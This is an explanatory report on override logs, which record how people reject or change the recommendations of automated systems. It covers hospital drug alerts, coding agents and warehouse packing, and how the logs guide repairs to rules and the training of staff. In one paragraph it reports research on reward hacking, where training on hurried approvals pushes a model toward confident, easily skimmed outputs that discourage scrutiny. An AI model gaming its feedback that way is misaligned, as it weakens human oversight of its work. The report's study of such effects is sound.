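# Tracking overrides and errors to retrain automated systems and their human operators

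## What an override log records and what it can teach

An override is a person's decision to reject, change or stop what an automated system recommended or was doing. For example, a doctor might prescribe a drug despite a warning, a warehouse packer might use a larger box than the software chose, or a safety driver might take the wheel. The system may follow fixed rules or use a model trained on data. The operator is anyone who uses or supervises the system and can overrule it.

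An automation error occurs when the system gives a wrong output or gives none when it should. Overrides and errors only partly overlap, because operators sometimes reject good advice and sometimes accept bad advice.

An override log records what the system proposed, what the operator did, when, and any reason the operator gave. Organisations keep these logs for their own purposes and, in some fields, because the law requires it. Engineers can use the log to change the system, by rewriting a rule or refitting a learned model on new data. Instructors can use it to train operators, by showing them which of their decisions went wrong and having them practise on similar cases. Both are forms of retraining, but it is hard to know which one an event calls for. When a nurse dismisses an alarm, for example, the log entry is the same whether the alarm's threshold was too low or the nurse misread the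 patient.

Both uses also happen more slowly than the override itself. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes real-time oversight from systemic oversight. A radiologist correcting an AI-written report for one patient is an example of real-time oversight. In systemic oversight, someone looks across many cases and may then retrain or redesign the system, or change the task, the staff or the organisation around it.

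### How a safeguard became a source of data

The idea of a human who stands by to prevent harm is older than the idea of learning from what that human does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to several origins. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, the human's responses serve as training data. With AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, one user now fills all these roles.

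In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a human watch a program learn Atari games for four and a half hours and block any action that would cause a "catastrophe", such as letting the paddle drop too low in Pong. They stored every proposed action with a label for whether the human had blocked it, and trained a classifier on those labels to do the blocking once the human stopped. No catastrophe occurred in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the program could die in more varied ways, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but never reached zero. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) calls this kind of supervision "learning from interventions".

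The labels in that experiment were unusually good. Two of the researchers served as overseers and looked at every frame of a slowed-down game, and they had chosen catastrophes that a person could recognise and avert at the last moment. They had therefore judged every action they let pass to be safe. In most workplaces, an acceptance carries much less information.

### Errors that nobody overrides

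When an operator accepts a wrong output, the log records an ordinary acceptance or nothing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people overseeing a coding agent whose work contained silent defects, which are faults with no visible symptom. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed such a defect. Their confidence stayed flat across tasks even though their success at finding defects varied widely. A log of those sessions would show a lot of activity but little indication that anything was wrong.

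Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without looking for evidence against it. It produces errors of commission, when people adopt a wrong output, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's predictions. The AI improved performance overall, but the researchers also measured a 7% rate of automation bias, counting cases in which an expert had been right alone and then accepted wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these cases more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

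Other set-ups give far worse figures. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

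*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups discounted correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. An override log is therefore likely to include some wrong overrides and to lack some that people should have made.

Finding the accepted errors takes evidence from outside the log:

- **Audits.** *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping, and requiring a documented reason for agreement as well as for disagreement.
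- **Later outcomes.** These can settle who was right, though in some fields outcomes exist only for cases decided one way, a problem known as selective labels.
- **Complaints.** Their number is a poor guide by itself, since people may not know the procedure or may fear the consequences of using it, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out.
- **Planted tests.** Someone inserts a known error and checks whether the operator catches it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions "reliance drills" as one suggested way to monitor over-reliance.

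### Four combinations, and two operators with the same override rate

The system's advice can be right or wrong, and the operator can accept or override it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these outcomes, uses "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. An override is appropriate if independent evidence shows it was right.

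Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and two operators each handle the full set.

| System | Operator's response | Result | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Correct decision | 880 | 810 |
| Right | Overrides | New error (under-reliance) | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong | Accepts | System's error stands (over-reliance) | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong | Overrides | Appropriate override | 80 | 10 |

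Operators A and B each override the system 100 times, a rate of 10%. Operator A ends with 40 errors and Operator B with 180. Without an operator there would have been 100 errors, so B's supervision does net harm.

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer has to tell signs of trouble from normal operation. Operator A overrides 80% of the wrong recommendations and about 2% of the right ones. Operator B overrides 10% of each, the same result on average as overriding 10% of all recommendations at random, so B's overrides provide no information about where the system fails.

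Suppose engineers treat each override as a label, the right answer for a model to learn. A's labels are 80% correct and B's are 10% correct. If the engineers use all the final decisions as labels, including acceptances, the gap narrows, with A's labels 96% correct and B's 82%. The system's own outputs were 90% correct, so an engineer who retrained it on B's decisions would be replacing its answers with less accurate ones.

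Nothing in the override rate separates these two people. Ground truth does, meaning the best available evidence of the right answer that is independent of both system and operator. An auditor who checked 50 overrides from each would expect to find about 40 correct ones from A and 5 from B. Accepted errors are harder to find. In 100 of A's acceptances the auditor would expect about two errors, and in 100 of B's about ten, so a small sample could easily mislead. (With more than two possible answers there is a further complication, because an operator can reject a wrong answer and substitute another wrong one.)

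The override rate also depends on what people count as an override. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found that many physicians withdrew an order after an alert and then entered it again. The researchers counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override, which their earlier definition would have missed. The rate also depends on how people supervise the system. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports Anthropic's finding that experienced users of its coding agent approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. For such a user, overrides per approval request and overrides per hour of work could easily move in opposite directions.

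The table above omits the user's own answer before the advice appears. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a scheme that starts from that answer, which makes it possible to distinguish someone who was right but then accepted wrong advice from someone who was wrong from the start. Ordinary logs record both as acceptances of wrong advice, although the first person may need practice in holding to a sound judgement and the second may need instruction in the task. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having users record their own view first, which also provides data for later analysis.

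### What a useful record contains

A record that is to support either kind of retraining needs more than a count of rejections.

| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| System version | Comparing behaviour before and after a change, and keeping faults of an old version out of the case against a new one |
| Inputs shown | Reconstructing what the operator could have known, and spotting facts that the system lacked |
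| System's output | Checking the proposal itself against ground truth |
| Operator's action, with any replacement answer | Learning from a correction, where a bare rejection leaves the preferred answer unknown |
| Reason | Grouping overrides by cause, most easily with reason codes, standard reasons that the operator picks from a list |
| Time taken | Noticing approvals too quick for the operator to have read the material |
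| Later outcome | Judging whether the override was appropriate |

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for much of this, as part of an open draft standard for recording work that people and AI agents share. In one example, an agent drafts a reply to a customer whose order arrived broken, and a reviewer rewrites one paragraph and adds a line about a goodwill credit. The record identifies the original draft by a digital fingerprint and stores the exact changes, the final text, the reviewer, the time, the relevant policies and some searchable tags. It also stores the reviewer's reason, which was that the tone was too procedural for a customer of eight years who had experienced repeated failures.

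One optional field, "intent_preserved", records whether the human refined the agent's answer or replaced it with a different decision. The customer reply counts as a refinement. In another of the paper's invented scenarios, a junior lawyer working with an AI assistant approves a contract that caps liability at 12 months of fees. A partner changes the cap to 24 months because of the client's special status and marks the change as a replacement. Frequent refinements suggest that an agent makes the right decisions but expresses them badly, while frequent replacements suggest that the decisions themselves are wrong. The partner also tags the case as one the junior should have escalated, so the record can help train the junior as well as correct the system.

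CHAP's example override has no field for the later outcome, and without that outcome nobody can tell whether the partner was right. Shahid and colleagues say that overrides should not automatically count as ground truth, since reviewers can be inconsistent, biased or rushed. They list trials across sectors as future work.

### Deciding whom to retrain

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, do put the outcome in the record, for instance a patient's blood pressure after 30 days. Their framework for clinical AI then sorts overrides into five types by cause:

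- **Context.** The clinician knows something that the chart lacks, so engineers should extend the system's inputs.
- **Judgment.** The clinician has the same information and disagrees, which is evidence against the recommendation itself.
- **Workflow.** The clinician agrees but has no time today, and the event should stay out of the training data.
- **Protocol.** A clinic rule takes precedence, and engineers should encode the rule.
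- **Capability.** The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice, and needs support or training.

Their example is a recommendation to start a heart-failure drug. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training knows the guideline but has never started the drug alone, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician, who accepts 95% of the recommendations she sees, accepts this one out of habit. A simple tally gives two votes for the recommendation and one against, but only the internist's response is good evidence about the drug.

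At scale, the mistake can remove good advice. If 35 of 50 clinicians override the recommendation because they doubt their own skill, a system that learns from the majority will stop making it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. It is hard to undo because it creates a feedback loop. Once the advice no longer appears, nobody can override it, so the log stops supplying the evidence that would restore it.

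The paper's remedy is to give more weight to capable clinicians. Each clinician gets a score κ between 0 and 1 for each clinical domain, and their responses are weighted by β₀ + β₁κ, where β₀ and β₁ are positive constants, so a novice's override still counts, but less. The scheme is circular because it estimates κ from how well the clinician's choices match the model that those choices helped to train. The framework therefore checks the trained model against patient outcomes kept outside this loop. That check could mislead, because doctors may override more often for sicker patients. Weighting by skill would also amplify any bias that the experts share. Clinicians do not label their overrides by type, so the system has to infer the type from patterns and stated reasons. The paper reports no test of the framework's predictions, so for now the framework is better used as a list of questions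 to ask about a log than as a proven method.

Acceptances can mislead a learning system as well. Mitchell and colleagues describe a tired overseer who approves anything fluent. If developers treat those approvals as success, training can favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make scrutiny even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to reward hacking, in which a model gains a high training score in a way its designers did not intend. They propose watching the operator's half of the record for signs such as review time that drops while the approval rate stays constant. A missed planted error could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining for the operator. They also acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, that an employer could use the data in performance reviews, and that the measures may lose their value once people work to satisfy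 them.

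## Hospital alerts: repairing rules and finding training needs from the same log

Clinicians use electronic health record software to read charts, order drugs and write notes. In many hospitals, the software also provides clinical decision support, which checks clinicians' actions against a set of rules and shows a warning or reminder when a rule's conditions are met. People usually write these rules by hand, so retraining the system mostly means editing a rule.

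*Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) describes one such rule at Partners HealthCare, the Boston hospital group now called Mass General Brigham. It covered patients taking digoxin, a heart drug that is riskier when potassium is low. If a patient's potassium was below 3.0 or there was no result from the past 90 days, the software displayed an alert recommending a repeat test and suggesting that the clinician consider a potassium supplement.

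The clinician can then override the alert or follow its recommendation, often by clicking an order inside it. An interruptive alert holds up the clinician's work until they respond, while a passive one only appears on the screen. Many interruptive alerts are "soft stops", which the clinician can dismiss with a click or two, but a "hard stop" blocks the order. When a clinician overrides an alert, the software may offer a list of reason codes, a comment box or both.

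### How often clinicians override, and how often they are right

Nanji, Seger and Slight (2018), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, studied three years of drug alerts at a 793-bed American teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of the alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs, and about 60% of the overrides were appropriate. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, found that physicians at two hospitals in Riyadh overrode 95.2% of 4,446,730 drug alerts between June 2015 and December 2017. Two clinical pharmacists checked 307 of those overrides against the patients' records and judged 79.5% appropriate.

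| Type of alert | US hospital: overrides judged appropriate | Riyadh: alerts overridden | Riyadh: overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Drug allergy | 96.5% | 91.3% | 62.2% |
| Drug interaction | – | 97.3% | 83.9% |
| Dose out of range | – | 97.8% | 88.9% |
| Substitute from the hospital's approved list | 82.5% | – | – |
| Different drug because of the patient's age | 26.4% | – | – |
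| Different drug because of kidney function | 2.2% | – | – |

A high override rate alone is not a good reason to switch off an alert. At the American hospital, clinicians were nearly always right to override duplicate-drug alerts but nearly always wrong to override kidney-function alerts.

The two sites' figures for allergy alerts also differ, by 34 points. The Riyadh sample contained only 37 of these alerts, so its figure could be off by about 16 points in either direction, but that is too little to explain the whole gap. The reviewers applied different criteria to different hospitals' records, and a hospital that relied on another's figures could easily silence the wrong alerts.

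The Riyadh pharmacists also checked whether each alert had followed its rule. Of the 307 alerts, 246 had, and 244 of the overrides were appropriate. So in at least 183 cases, the alert fired as designed and the physician was right to dismiss it, which means the rule itself was the problem. For example, a physician prescribing nine milligrams of warfarin, a blood thinner, may have to combine tablets of different strengths, which the system can flag as duplicates.

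Duplicate-drug warnings made up almost 80% of the Riyadh alerts. For every 100 drugs physicians ordered for inpatients, the system produced 323 alerts of all kinds. Such volumes can cause alert fatigue, in which frequent irrelevant alerts unintentionally train clinicians to dismiss alerts by habit, including the few that matter.

Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, report that clinicians at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. But 70% of the alerts concerned a drug the patient had already received, and in 52% the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. A clinician who dismissed those alerts without reading them may often have been right.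 For this reason, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) cautions against treating an override as a sign of fatigue or unsafe care.

Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could perhaps suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts by treating earlier doses as evidence that the patient tolerates the drug. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since a patient with a recorded allergy often received the earlier dose because a clinician overrode an earlier alert. If the clinician did so by reflex, the dose is weak evidence that anyone judged the drug safe. The dose is good evidence of tolerance only if someone also checks that no reaction followed.

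Very high override rates are not inevitable. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports on an alert targeted at patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 of these alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and the remaining figures imply a rate of 4% when the patient had not. Rheumatologists overrode 57% and emergency clinicians 4%. Given these numbers, engineers could exempt patients who have taken the drug before, and instructors could talk to the rheumatologists.

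### Reason codes and their failure

Hospitals collect reason codes partly to settle such questions. In Riyadh the software required physicians to pick an entry from a menu, but they picked "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides and "physician approved override" for another 43%. The second entry only restates that an override took place. Together the two account for 81% of 4.2 million overrides. Physicians also typed 13,461 free-text reasons, of which 68% were meaningless, such as a single letter or "Gjgfh".

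Alsaidan and colleagues recommend removing the empty option and teaching physicians why the reasons matter, but removing the option may not achieve much by itself. In Birmingham, clinicians' most common reason for overriding an allergy alert was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", which does not mention an allergy. Physicians told Masud and colleagues informally that they anticipate the false alerts and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. They chose "Allergy information not correct" only 469 times in the year, although more than half of the alerts concerned patients who had received the drug since the allergy was recorded.

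Even a code that people choose deliberately can have two meanings. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) examined the code "Inaccurate warning" in the six intensive care units of an American hospital. Only 22 of the 493 clinicians who overrode alerts ever used it, for 1% of all overrides. Two reviewers read the charts for the 93 such overrides that concerned doses, allergies or drug interactions:

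- **Allergy alerts:** 40 of 48 overrides were appropriate, most often because the patient had tolerated the drug before.
- **Dose alerts:** 21 of 30 were appropriate. Some of the rules took no account of treatments such as dialysis.
- **Interaction alerts:** none of the 15 was appropriate. Most involved combinations that can disturb the heart's rhythm, and the paper suggests that staff may have thought close monitoring made the warning irrelevant.

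Engineers can fix the problems in the first two groups, while instructors can address the third through training. All three groups have the same code, so distinguishing them required chart review. Staff corrected only one of the allergy records involved, so the same false alerts could return at the next order.

Codes written for one alert can be more useful. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers a 2025 study of a blood-pressure alert for patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 59.6% of its 1,243 firings, most commonly giving the reason "will repeat the blood pressure measurement". Because this reason describes a planned action, an auditor can check the chart to see whether it happened.

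### Cranky comments

Searching free-text comments for broken rules began at Partners by accident, when a student researcher reviewing overrides noticed that some comments sounded angry. Aaron and colleagues then checked the complaints systematically. Of the 282 rules that fired between May 2015 and March 2017, 120 had at least ten comments. For each of these rules, a reviewer read up to 50 comments, opened the patients' charts, and compared what had happened with what the rule was supposed to do. A second reviewer checked the findings.

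They classed 62 rules as broken and 13 as working but in need of improvement, together about 26% of all active rules. A rule counted as broken if even one alert contradicted its stated logic. However, nobody investigated the 162 rules with few or no comments, so the true share of faulty rules could be higher.

The digoxin rule was one of the broken ones. When a blood sample was spoiled, the laboratory entered a word such as "hemolyzed" in the potassium field, and the rule fired as if the potassium were low or missing. One clinician had written "Inappropriate warning as K [potassium] is 4.3". After engineers changed the rule to require a number, the rule's weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474. Another rule triggered alerts for blood tests on patients taking cyclosporine, an immune-suppressing drug, even if they used it only as eye drops. Engineers fixed that too, but the number of alerts did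 not fall significantly.

Because reading everything takes time, the team compared three ways to choose which rules to investigate first. The first ranked rules by the share of their alerts that drew a comment. The second ranked them by the share of their comments containing words or punctuation from a "cranky" list of signs of annoyance. The third used a Naïve Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model that learns from labelled comments which words suggest a problem. The final row below shows the expected result of a random order.

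| Ranking method | Faulty rules in top 10 | Faulty rules in top 20 | Faulty rules in top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people comment | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| Cranky word list | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Naïve Bayes classifier | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Random order | 6 | 12 or 13 | 19 |

The precision of the top 20 was therefore 40% for comment frequency, 80% for the word list and 85% for the classifier. Comment frequency did worse than chance. The classifier needed hand-labelled comments and did little better than the word list, so the hospital dropped it and had staff read all the comments each day, with the cranky ones highlighted.

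Comments can expose a rule that has been wrong from the start, which a monitor for sudden changes in alert numbers would miss. They help much less when an alert fails to appear. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found such failures particularly difficult to detect.

### From comment to repair in four hours

Rubins, McCoy and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement*, describe how this reading became routine at Mass General Brigham and at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. From January 2019 to June 2022, clinicians at the two organisations left 623,270 comments when they overrode alerts. The project left out drug warnings such as interaction alerts, which may be one reason why the comments were so much more useful than those in Riyadh. The process has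 five steps:

1. Each night, a database query collects the previous day's override comments.
2. A program applies the cranky-comments method to them.
3. An automatic email sends the comments, with details of each alert, to the team that maintains the rules.
4. Every working day, analysts and clinicians on the team read the comments and investigate new problems, often by opening the patient's chart to see whether the alert should have fired.
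5. The team repairs the rule if necessary. It also writes to the clinician, either to ask for more information or to explain what the alert is for.

The explanation in the last step is a small piece of training for the operator who has just shown a need for it.

The alerts also carry a smiling, a neutral and a frowning face. Clicking one opens a feedback form, which sends the clinician's comments to the team immediately. These forms brought in only 2,639 comments, but a larger share of them pointed to something that needed changing. A frown without a comment did not help the team, because they could not tell whether the alert or the software as a whole had annoyed the clinician.

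The forms helped the team catch an error in an alert that warns anaesthetists about monoamine oxidase inhibitors, drugs that can interact with anaesthesia. While staff were preparing a document about the alert, someone changed its rule to fire for every patient over 18 so that it would be easier to take a screenshot. The altered rule went into live use by mistake. Complaints arrived through the forms within minutes of the clinics opening, much earlier than reports through the ordinary help desk. The team repaired the rule within four hours, but the alert had already appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. It now appears in an average of 1.5 encounters a day.

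In another case, a single override comment led the team to an error in a rule. An alert warned anaesthetists when a patient about to have heart bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, in the previous 24 hours. One user wrote that the patient "already received beta blocker". The chart showed two doses of carvedilol, which is a beta blocker but was missing from the list of drugs the rule checked. Once the team added it, the alert fired 97% less often. Aaron and colleagues had found the same omission in a different rule a few years earlier.

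Other complaints led to different repairs. At a small community hospital, an alert kept prompting doctors to assign patients to a "primary team". The hospital had no such teams, so the organisation turned the alert off there. Users of eight new sepsis alerts objected that their patients did not have sepsis. The team decided the wording was the main fault and rewrote the alerts to show the risk factors, vital signs and test results behind each warning. The alerts fired as often as before, though clinicians seemed to like them better. Sepsis alerts are still hard to get right. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports interviews at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where one clinician could not recall ever catching a new case of sepsis because of the alert.

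Rubins and colleagues also classified a random sample of 200 comments from the two channels. The largest group, 22%, gave a clinical exception or another reason for the override. In 19% the alert had fired inappropriately, in 14% it had gone to the wrong person, and in 6% the user had misunderstood the alert or the recommended procedure.

Some users typed their passwords into the comment box, so the team had to add a filter to keep them out of the daily email. Others left instructions such as "please discuss with patient", apparently believing that a colleague would see them, but the comments went only to the people who maintain the rules.

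Mass General Brigham spends about an hour each working day reading comments and up to another half hour on charts. The team chose the four repairs as examples, so we can't tell from them how often a comment leads to a repair.

### Sharing out the reading

Vanderbilt clinicians wrote 85,886 comments in the year to September 2023, an average of 239 per alert. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could summarise such comments. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced, to group the reasons for overriding in 3,919 comments on eight alerts and quote examples of each. Two physicians independently summarised the same comments.

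Five experts then rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written which. GPT-4's summaries scored higher for completeness, 3.4 against 2.7, and both sets scored 4.5 for accuracy. The experts found nothing that GPT-4 had made up. The test was small, but it suggests that the volume of comments no longer has to be the obstacle. Even an accurate summary, though, can't make up for careless reasons in the comments.

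Vanderbilt had earlier tried sharing the work with the people who see the alerts. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) presents its Clickbusters programme as a way to improve safety and reduce burnout. The programme enlisted 28 clinicians between March and September 2020. Clinicians and specialists took alerts through a ten-step review, removing some, changing when or for whom others fired, and leaving some alone. The programme's sponsors or a clinical committee decided on each proposed change, and volunteers could win prizes, according to the medical centre's news service (VUMC, 2022). Liu and her co-workers report that the programme cut unnecessary alert firings by 15%.

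### Learning exceptions from three million responses

A reviewer can consider only a few possible exceptions to a rule at a time, and may not think of rare settings such as a hospice. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, therefore looked for exceptions in clinicians' responses to alerts. They collected 2,991,823 firings of 139 Vanderbilt alerts from 2019 and 2020. For each firing, they recorded whether the clinician accepted the alert and 2,689 features known before it appeared, such as the patient's diagnoses and the clinician's department. Clinicians accepted 12.3% of the alerts.

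They then trained models to predict acceptance. Given one accepted and one rejected alert, the best model would rank the accepted one higher about 92% of the time. It classified 91.2% of alerts correctly, only slightly better than the roughly 88% it would have got by always predicting rejection.

The group had already built a model that, in a test, could have suppressed 54.1% of drug alerts but would also have suppressed 430 that clinicians had accepted. Its predictions were hard to turn into changes to hand-written rules. The new method used three programs to extract readable IF-THEN rules. One example is that IF a patient is in hospice care, THEN clinicians are less likely to accept a breast cancer screening alert. The suggested change is to stop showing that alert for hospice patients.

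A suggestion had to pass seven statistical tests. One of them estimates the probability that the true acceptance rate is very low. In the paper's invented example, the screening alert fired for 1,000 hospice patients and clinicians accepted it 16 times. The observed rate is 1.6%, but the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower.

The calculation starts by treating every acceptance rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, which statisticians write as Beta(1,1). Each acceptance adds one to the first number and each non-acceptance adds one to the second:

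Beta(1 + 16, 1 + 984) = Beta(17,985)

This distribution has a mean of 17/1,002, or about 1.7%, and the probability that the true acceptance rate is at most 2% is 0.782. The study required a probability above 0.5, so the suggestion passes this test.

The advantage over a plain percentage appears when there are few cases. If the alert had fired ten times and never been accepted, the observed acceptance rate would be zero, but Beta(1,11) gives a probability of only 0.20 that the true rate is 2% or less. That probability would pass 0.5 only after 34 rejections in a row.

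The researchers compared the 1,727 suggestions that passed every test with the log of changes that Vanderbilt staff had made to the alerts, and found that 76 matched a change wholly or partly. Interviews with clinicians and other staff identified another 20 helpful suggestions. Together, these 96 suggestions would have prevented 278,807 of the firings, or 9.3%.

Only about one suggestion in 18 was helpful, so reviewers don't have to think of exceptions themselves but still have to sort through many unhelpful ones. Two alerts account for 92% of the removable firings. One asks staff to confirm that a patient in transit has reached the assigned bed, and the other concerns home medications that still need a decision. Liu and colleagues think hospitals with less thorough manual review than Vanderbilt's might gain more. However, the figure comes from old data, and they did not measure any effect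 on patients.

### When the alert should stay and the staff need training

Two of the rejected suggestions concerned alerts that reviewers wanted to keep even though clinicians mostly ignored them. The first alert appears when a patient's answers to the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard questionnaire, suggest suicidal thoughts. Its instructions are to assess the patient immediately and order suitable observation. Clinicians whose primary department was a psychiatric consultation service seldom accepted the alert, so the suggestion was not to show it to them.

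The reviewer refused, reasoning that the department a clinician logs in under does not affect whether the warning is appropriate. The low acceptance rate might instead be "an opportunity for focused provider re-education".

The second alert reminds nurses to record a child's weight, which clinicians need to calculate many drug doses. Staff at one of Vanderbilt's adult hospitals rarely accepted it, and the method proposed switching it off there. The reviewer again disagreed, saying that staff education might need reinforcing if children at that hospital were going without a recorded weight for the first two to four hours of an emergency visit.

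Statistically, these suggestions look just like the one about hospice patients. They differ in whether the patient still needs the recommended action, which the click log does not record. Routine cancer screening is unlikely to help a hospice patient, but a patient who may be suicidal needs an assessment no matter who sees the alert. Silencing the suicide alert for one department would also have stopped the logging that revealed the pattern, which is the suppression bias that Singh and colleagues describe.

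A hospital cannot simply write new rules for exceptions based on the patient and provide training for exceptions based on the clinician, because some of the good suggestions for rules concerned the setting or the clinician's job. For example, reviewers agreed that an alert about the first dose of warfarin should not appear at anticoagulation visits, because almost none of those patients are new to the drug.

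The case for training was also unproven. Liu and colleagues counted a response as non-acceptance whenever the clinician took no action through the alert. A psychiatric consultant who dismissed the alert and then carried out the assessment would count as having rejected it, even though the consultant might well have been at the bedside to do that assessment. The reviewer of the weight alert therefore made the advice conditional on what the charts showed. If the charts contain the assessments and weights, the alert is redundant for those staff and engineers can narrow it. Missing entries would make training a reasonable response, though a staff shortage could also explain them. The paper proposes the training but reports no trial of it.

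Sometimes neither remedy is available. The method generated a suggestion to drop an alert about naloxone, the antidote to opioid overdose, for patients who were only getting a prescription refilled. A Vanderbilt committee discussed this several times and kept the alert, because Tennessee law strongly encourages doctors to prescribe the antidote.

### Eleven alerts at Mayo Clinic

In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) started instead with the alerts that people overrode most. Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, had about 1,500 different interruptive alerts in the first half of 2023, and 11 of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Clinicians overrode these 11 about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest.

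The researchers took the list to a panel of more than 30 doctors, nurses, pharmacists, managers and technical staff, and asked why each alert existed and why people overrode it. The most overridden alert prompted physicians to verify the drugs a patient had been taking at home. It often fired because a physician had opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished with it. Several others reminded nurses of steps that regulations required, so an override rate of 86% on one of them is not enough reason to remove it. Around half of all the interruptions had a similar purpose.

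The list also included a suicide-risk alert for nurses, with an override rate of 98%. Vanderbilt's reviewer had proposed staff training for a neglected suicide alert, but Mayo's panel blamed the design of its own. The alert fired if a diagnosis such as depression appeared anywhere on the patient's problem list, even if the patient had come in for something else, and it gave the nurse nothing to click on to address the risk, so training nurses to obey it would have been a mistake. However, the panel reached its view in discussion and could not give precise details about each alert, so it was better at choosing which alerts to investigate than at proving what was wrong with them.

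One alert that did get a closer look warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. Overrides of it rose steeply in April 2023, until they made up almost 10% of the total. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. But Mayo had just ended universal masking for COVID-19, and most of the overrides came from one site with especially complex patients and many new nurses.

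In interviews, bedside nurses told Al Wahsh and colleagues that they thought the alert was outside their job, so the problem was probably not a lack of training among new nurses. Their view was reasonable because infection specialists had wanted the alert to list patients for their own administrators to follow up, and a later change made it interrupt nurses and doctors. The researchers recommended sending it silently to the administrators alone. They do not yet know how their approach affects alert fatigue or patients in the long run.

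## Warehouse packing and retail pricing: which overrides to learn from and which to block

A hospital that wants to know whether an override was right usually needs someone to read the patient's chart. Online retailers get much of the answer automatically. Their systems record how long each parcel took to pack and what each product earned at each price, whether or not anyone overrode the algorithm, and the figures arrive within days. (Bail courts are less fortunate, since nobody sees how a jailed defendant would have behaved on release.)

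Those records still don't show what would have happened to the same item without the override. Retailers can find out by randomly choosing which parcels or products get a different treatment. The two groups will then be alike on average in everything else, so a large difference in results must come from the treatment. Little is at stake with a single parcel or pair of shoes, so a company can do this hundreds of thousands of times.

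### Packing orders at Alibaba

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. For each order, an algorithm prescribes which items to pack, in what sequence and in which box, to minimize empty space. Workers deviated from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing.

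The researchers distinguish two kinds of deviation. In an information deviation, the worker has information that the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. For example, Alibaba's algorithm did not account for whether items could be folded or squeezed, so workers could fit some orders into a smaller box than it prescribed (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022, *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*). In a complexity deviation, the worker is unable or unwilling to carry out the prescribed packing. An order with many items or odd shapes may fit its box in only a few arrangements, so the worker uses a larger box instead.

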